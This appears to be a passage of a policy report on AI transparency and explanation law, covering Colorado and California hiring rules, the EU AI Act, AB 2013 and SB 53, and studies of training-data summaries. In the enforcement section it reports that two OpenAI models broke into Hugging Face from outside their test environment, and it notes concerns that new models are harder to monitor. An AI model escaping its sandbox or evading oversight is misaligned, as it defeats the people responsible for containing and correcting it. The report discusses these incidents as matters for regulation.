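| Effect of human review | The Act still applies if the score materially influenced the decision | The rules don't apply if the review was genuine |
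| What she can learn | The software's role, name, version and developer, and the kinds of data used; under the draft rules, also the principal reasons and her score | The system's purpose, how it processed her data, its output and how the business used it |
| Correction | Factual errors, but not opinions, predictions or scores | A general right in California's privacy law; the rules on automated decisions don't mention it |
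| A second decision | Human review, where commercially reasonable | A way to opt out, or a human appeal |

California exempts a business from offering an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system solely to assess people's ability to do a job and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. She might therefore learn how the software scored her but have no right to appeal the decision.

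In Colorado, the argument will probably be about how much the score mattered. The August draft rules presume that a score or rank influenced a decision if the reviewer saw it and the outcome matched it, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). To rebut this, an employer would need evidence of independent judgement, such as notes the recruiter made before seeing the ranking. That seems fair, because only the employer can produce such evidence. But in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption to what the Act says.

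Colorado's right to correct data covers facts but not judgements. If the software wrongly recorded that the applicant had no driving licence, she can have that corrected. If the model rated her "a weak communicator", she can only ask for a human review. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, which here would include her CV, and must not simply defer to the score.

### How far the new state rules can be enforced

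Colorado's Act replaced a broader 2024 law before that law took effect. According to Davis Polk (2026), legislators dropped the earlier law's compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Disclosure after a decision must now provide much of the protection that those duties would have provided beforehand.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so the applicant can't sue the company for sending her a vague letter. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company normally gets 60 days to fix it. The Act gives the state's law department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, on the assumption that it needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, which is too little staff time to check many rejection letters.

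The rules may also change. The state published a second draft on 6 October and must adopt final rules before the Act takes effect. Crenshaw objects that several provisions still go beyond the Act and asks for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the Act.

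In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold in California, arguing that the scores it gives candidates for employers are consumer reports under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they are right, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it, and she could dispute errors with the company that compiled it. That would give her more than Colorado's Act does, because she could act before the decision was final and sue if the companies broke the law.

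The argument is stronger against a company that gathers information about candidates and sells its assessment of them than against one that supplies a language model. The AI developer in the Denver example processes whatever text the vendor sends and doesn't compile files on applicants.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

Colorado and California both base their rules on the decision and treat the language model as one possible tool for making it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*. They argue that lawmakers designed many of their methods for predictive models, and that generative models differ in four ways that matter for regulation.

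The first is generality. Predictive models for hiring, lending and renting all help someone make a decision, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency. The model that ranked the CVs can also write children's stories and computer code, which raise quite different concerns. Rules that cover all these uses would have to be based on what they have in common, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues expect such rules to be broad but shallow.

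Generative models are also harder to evaluate. A developer can test a credit model on past loans held back from training, and another tester with the same data should get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task to test. Benchmarks measure broad abilities, often with multiple-choice questions, and a good score doesn't show how the model will rank warehouse managers under a particular vendor's instructions. The vendor and the employer can evaluate the tool more easily because they know what it is for and can test it on pairs of CVs that differ in one respect.

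Generative models also raise legal issues that predictive models mostly didn't, including defamation, copying of protected works and help with building weapons. Each issue has its own body of law and experts, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a single AI law could handle them all well.

The last difference is in the supply chain. The developer of a predictive model usually knows what the customer will do with it, while the provider of a general-purpose model can't foresee most uses. Courts generally limit liability to harm that a company could have foreseen, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes planned by phone. Companies along the chain may also adapt the model until nobody can separate the original from the changes.

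Wang and colleagues overstate this contrast. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet sold scores to companies that couldn't explain them long before companies used language models to rank CVs. Companies also can't always blame the adaptation. If a vendor has only written a prompt, it is using the same model as every other customer, and someone can test that model with and without the prompt to separate their effects. This is much harder once the vendor has trained the model further on its own data.

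Wang and colleagues conclude from these differences that regulators should usually target uses and consequences. A threshold based on computing power can miss a small model that spreads misinformation and cover a harmless one used to study the climate, and companies can redesign their products to stay below it. Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties only if rules about uses demonstrably can't address a risk, the risk is severe and plausible, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Their examples include catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons, and fake sexual images of real people.

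The applicant's case supports their view of who should have to explain the decision. The employer should, because only it knows why it needed a warehouse manager and why it read just 20 CVs, and because the applicant has no relationship with the AI developer.

It also shows the limits of relying on the employer alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that providers shouldn't escape responsibility, because they control what they release and there are few of them. A small vendor can't make a large AI developer keep an old model available or announce every change. A law could require both, and one provider's compliance could cover thousands of employers. If a model gives lower scores to people with career gaps, it may do so for many employers. Each employer sees only its own rejections, so the provider is better placed to find and correct the fault.

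The provider of a general-purpose model can reasonably object to explaining each hiring decision on the grounds that it cannot foresee how customers will use the model. That is a weak reason to refuse to provide stable version numbers, notice of changes and access to old versions for long enough to settle complaints, since the provider can do all of this without knowing what the customer does. It is probably best to require the employer to explain the decision and the provider to give the employer what it needs to do so.

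### False statements, advice and search

Many uses of generative models involve no decision about anyone. In 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his sons. The answer also contained true details about his family and home town. OpenAI had made no decision about him, so the rights to have an automated decision explained didn't apply.

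The GDPR's general rules still require companies to keep personal data accurate and let people see, correct or erase data about themselves. These rights suit records better than language models, because the false story may not be stored as a sentence that OpenAI could look up and delete. In an earlier complaint, from 2024, noyb reported that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure, and that OpenAI offered to block the answer but said it couldn't correct it. Blocking may be enough for someone who wants the story to stop spreading. An explanation would help him less, unless the model had taken the story from a web page that he could get removed.

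If an employer asked a chatbot about Holmen and then rejected him, the rejection would be a decision based partly on the chatbot's false statement. Holmen would be in much the same position as a borrower whose credit file contains a court judgment against someone else.

People who only ask a chatbot for advice have fewer rights to an explanation. Someone who turns down a job at a chatbot's suggestion can ask it for reasons, but no law described here makes the provider give accurate ones. Colorado's Act excludes search and product recommendations from the decisions it covers. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* also summarises the state's Chatbot Safety Act, which requires operators to disclose that users are talking to an AI, protect minors and respond to signs of self-harm, and bars presenting chatbots' answers as equivalent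 to licensed professional services. The summary doesn't mention a duty to explain an answer.

The Digital Services Act could add duties for answers that draw on web searches. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, above the threshold of 45 million for a very large search engine. The additional duties begin only four months after the Commission formally designates a service, and in autumn 2025 it was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT's search.

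Designation would require yearly risk assessments, along with the audits, access for researchers and option without profiling described earlier. The duty to publish main parameters applies to online platforms and may not extend to a stand-alone search engine. Even if it did, users would learn how ChatGPT generally selects web pages, but not why it produced a particular false sentence from them.

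## Disclosure about a whole generative model

Laws that directly regulate large generative models require model-level disclosure, meaning that the provider must publish or file information about the whole model, such as its training data, tests and known limits. They rarely require reasons for individual outputs. One practical ground for this is that a popular model answers a huge number of prompts every day, most of which have nothing to do with a decision about anyone. Another is that a model's own explanation of an answer often leaves out what influenced the answer. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* accepts that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision.

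Some questions are about the model as a whole, and an explanation of a single output wouldn't help answer them. For example, a publisher may want to know whether a company trained a model on its articles, and a regulator may want to know whether a model could help someone break into a power grid's computers.

### Who receives what

The AI Act sets out the European duties, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. California has two laws, AB 2013 on training data and SB 53 on the safety of the most advanced models.

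| Recipient | What the provider must supply | Law |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, on request | Technical documentation of how the provider trained and tested the model, with the test results | AI Act, Article 53 |
| Companies that build on the model | What the model can and can't do, and how to integrate it | AI Act, Article 53 |
| The public in the EU | A summary of the training content | AI Act, Article 53 |
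| AI Office, for the most capable models | Reports of serious incidents | AI Act, Article 55 |
| The public in California | A high-level summary of the training data | AB 2013 |
| The public and California's emergency services office | For the public, a safety framework and a report on each new model; for the office, reports of serious incidents | SB 53 |

If the Denver job applicant's case had happened in the EU, the recruiting software vendor would have been entitled to documentation of the language model's abilities and limits. This documentation might have helped the vendor write better instructions, but it probably wouldn't have revealed that the model gives lower scores to people with career gaps, because the provider had no particular reason to test for that.

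Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence must still publish the training summary, but they don't have to prepare the documents for the AI Office or other companies. This exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, which the AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against theft.

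The AI Office published a six-page template for the training summary in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes three parts, in which the provider identifies itself and the model, lists its data sources by type (public datasets, private data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data), and explains how it respected limits on data mining and removed illegal content. The summary's purpose, according to the AI Act's preamble, is to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights.

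AB 2013 requires similar disclosures but doesn't provide a template. Developers must state, among other things, where their data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included personal information or copyrighted material. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the legislature weakened the bill. After companies objected that the bill would expose trade secrets, lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range.

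SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither California law gives anyone a right to an explanation of an output.

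### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

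According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider, so a vendor given poor documentation can now complain there. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

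AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, but it doesn't name an agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if they lost money because of the failure to disclose.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it forces companies to speak and destroys their trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law. On appeal, California has argued that the law serves an important interest in public transparency (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026.

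### What companies have disclosed

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured disclosure since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of their index, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with a point for each one on which a company disclosed enough. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, such as the five largest sources of licensed data. Another 30 concern the model and its release, including whether the company has a public procedure for naming and retiring versions. The remaining 36 concern how people use the model and what the company does about misuse. Only one indicator, whether users can see the text a model generates before its answer, comes close to an explanation of a single output.

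| Edition | Companies | How the researchers got the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Collected what was public | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; the researchers collected the rest | 40.7 |

In 2025 IBM scored 95, the highest result in any edition, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon all finished in the middle. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

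The averages exaggerate how much companies' behaviour changed. The 2024 edition was the first to ask companies for reports, which prompted them to publish new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies they had never scored, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A few changes are easier to interpret, such as AI21 Labs disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

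Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a company's decision not to take part. But a customer who needs the information has to search for it just as the researchers did. Letting people download a model didn't guarantee good documentation. Among the companies that do, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

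Blankvoort and colleagues looked for training summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty began. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many major providers had released updated models since the AI Office published its template. They found four from smaller organisations and a similar document in the files of Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They scored all five out of 242 points, with more weight on the most important questions. In the table, "transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether readers can find and understand it.

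| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft hadn't labelled its document as the required summary, so its low score doesn't prove a breach. The search also shows only what providers did before the Commission could fine them for non-compliance, and the large companies may have published summaries since.

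### Comparing one summary with another

Developers' responses to AB 2013 are as hard to compare as platforms' differing interpretations of "main parameters". Shen and colleagues report that OpenAI posted a short document listing public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. That description would fit nearly any large developer. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, saying that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every required item, but Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

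The European template does better, since Blankvoort and colleagues could assess five documents against the same questions. But its free-text boxes let providers answer in very different ways. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows "all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bielik's provider referred readers to other documents for details of its public data sources. The template requires relatively little information about licensed data, so Bria, which trained only on such data, could earn an A for usefulness without revealing much.

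A common format therefore helps, but its questions need to be narrow, stay the same for several years, and have answers in a set form, such as a number, a date or a choice from a list. There were good reasons to revise the Foundation Model Transparency Index's indicators, but the changes make it impossible to say exactly how far transparency fell.

### Checking a summary against the data

None of these studies found a published training summary to be false, but they weren't designed to. Blankvoort and colleagues scored the documents without access to the training data, so a provider could invent its sources and still get a high grade.

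Unlike the researchers who tested TikTok's explanations, outsiders have no record of what a company fed into its model, and they can't reliably infer it from the model's output. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can learn from a text without reproducing it, so its failure to quote a novel doesn't prove that the developer left the novel out. It can also produce a passage word for word that wasn't in its training data, by joining fragments from other texts. Other facts, such as whether people consented or how much the company paid its data workers, leave no trace in the model.

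The best evidence that unchecked disclosures go wrong comes from food labelling. Advocates often compare AI disclosure to nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues examined how accurate those labels have been. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Disclosures about training data are harder to check, because reconstructing a dataset is much more difficult than measuring the vitamins in a packet of cereal.

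The AI Office is in a stronger position than outside researchers because it can demand documents and evaluate models. Uuk describes an open letter from November in which civil society groups and researchers warn that the most demanding duties still rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims on matters such as computing power and test results. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

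Test results need checking too. If a developer trained a model on a benchmark's questions, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

### Who can use the information

One of the original arguments for AB 2013 was that Californians can't make informed purchases without knowing what data went into an AI product. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained Grok on one of her drawings. A summary under AB 2013 might name a dataset and the months when the company collected it, which would give her somewhere to look, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of works. The European template would show her only the largest tenth, by volume, of the websites that the provider scraped (fewer for small providers), so a personal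 website would rarely appear.

To answer her question, the provider would have to let her look up the drawing in its dataset. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and report that no current policy requires it. They compare lawmakers' aims for disclosure with what achieving each aim would require.

| Aim | What someone would need |
|---|---|
| To choose products that don't use personal data | A statement of whether the data include any |
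| To learn whether a model trained on one's own work or data | A way to look up an item in the dataset |
| To judge whether the data represent a population | A large random sample, or all of the data |
| To find out whether data workers had decent conditions | Details of who they were and what they earned |

A longer public document wouldn't close these gaps for ordinary readers. American home loans come with around 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and haven't stopped predatory lending. Shen and colleagues would prefer disclosures written for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn them into advice. Even well-informed consumers may have little choice among models, since developers train most large ones on as much of the internet as they can collect.

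xAI argues that AB 2013 doesn't explain what use the information would be to consumers and that its real beneficiaries are competitors. The first half of that argument is plausible for the vague summaries published so far. But a summary as vague as OpenAI's gives competitors very little either, and the illustrator could use a more specific one.

### Proposals and objections

Blankvoort and colleagues want the AI Office to add more structured questions to its template and host all the summaries on one website, with an online form for providers. Cost is a weak objection to these changes, because the four labelled summaries came from fairly small organisations, and the highest-scoring one came from a publicly minded Swiss research project. A company that can afford to train a leading model can also fill in six pages, provided that it kept track of its data.

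Appel (2024) argues in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* for outside scrutiny of chatbots because, like social media, they determine what content people see, and neither users nor most experts can observe how. Appel recommends short explanations for users, independent oversight, access for researchers, and compulsory audits like those for large platforms. Researchers would need lasting access, permission to publish, and a "safe harbour" from legal action when they test a system in good faith.

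Appel presents Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" button as part of a playbook that AI companies could learn from. The button's explanations were incomplete and sometimes misleading, and it took outside researchers to discover this, which is a reason to prefer the other recommendations. The argument for researcher access is even stronger for chatbots. As Appel notes, a platform that removes a post leaves a visible gap, while a chatbot usually applies its rules before it answers. A user can't tell that something is missing. Researchers can find such omissions by sending the same questions thousands of times, if the provider's terms allow it.

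Shen and colleagues are more sceptical of disclosure. They argue that it is the wrong tool for some policy goals and that lawmakers shouldn't require statements nobody can verify. They also note that an honest summary can expose a company to lawsuits. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues mention, whereas the penalty for breaking AB 2013 is up to $2,500 per violation, so a developer with something to hide would do better to stay vague. European fines change that calculation, since 3 per cent of a $50 billion turnover is also $1.5 billion.

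Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what a company publishes than what it shows a regulator. The Court of Justice made the same distinction in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The AI Office could apply it by comparing a sample of public summaries with providers' internal records each year and publishing only whether they matched. That would need skilled staff, but far fewer than checking every summary.

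A lookup service could also let the illustrator check whether her drawing is in the dataset without making the dataset public. The service would have to recognize cropped or altered copies, and guard against people using it to find out whether the dataset contains someone else's private data. Someone would also have to check that the service searches the real dataset.

Some technical methods may eventually reduce the need to trust the provider. A writer could publish a random sentence on her website and keep 999 similar ones to herself. A later model that wasn't trained on the published sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it a higher probability than all the others. This test requires access to the model's probabilities, and a developer might filter out such sentences before training. Providers could also publish a digital fingerprint of a dataset before training and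 later prove that they used nothing else. But changing one character changes the fingerprint, so it can't show whether the data contained a lightly edited copy of a book.

Security is the most serious objection to publishing test results in full. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack could show attackers how to do the same. SB 53 lets developers black out passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why. That is a reasonable compromise if someone outside the company can read the original, because otherwise a developer could use the exception to hide an embarrassing result.
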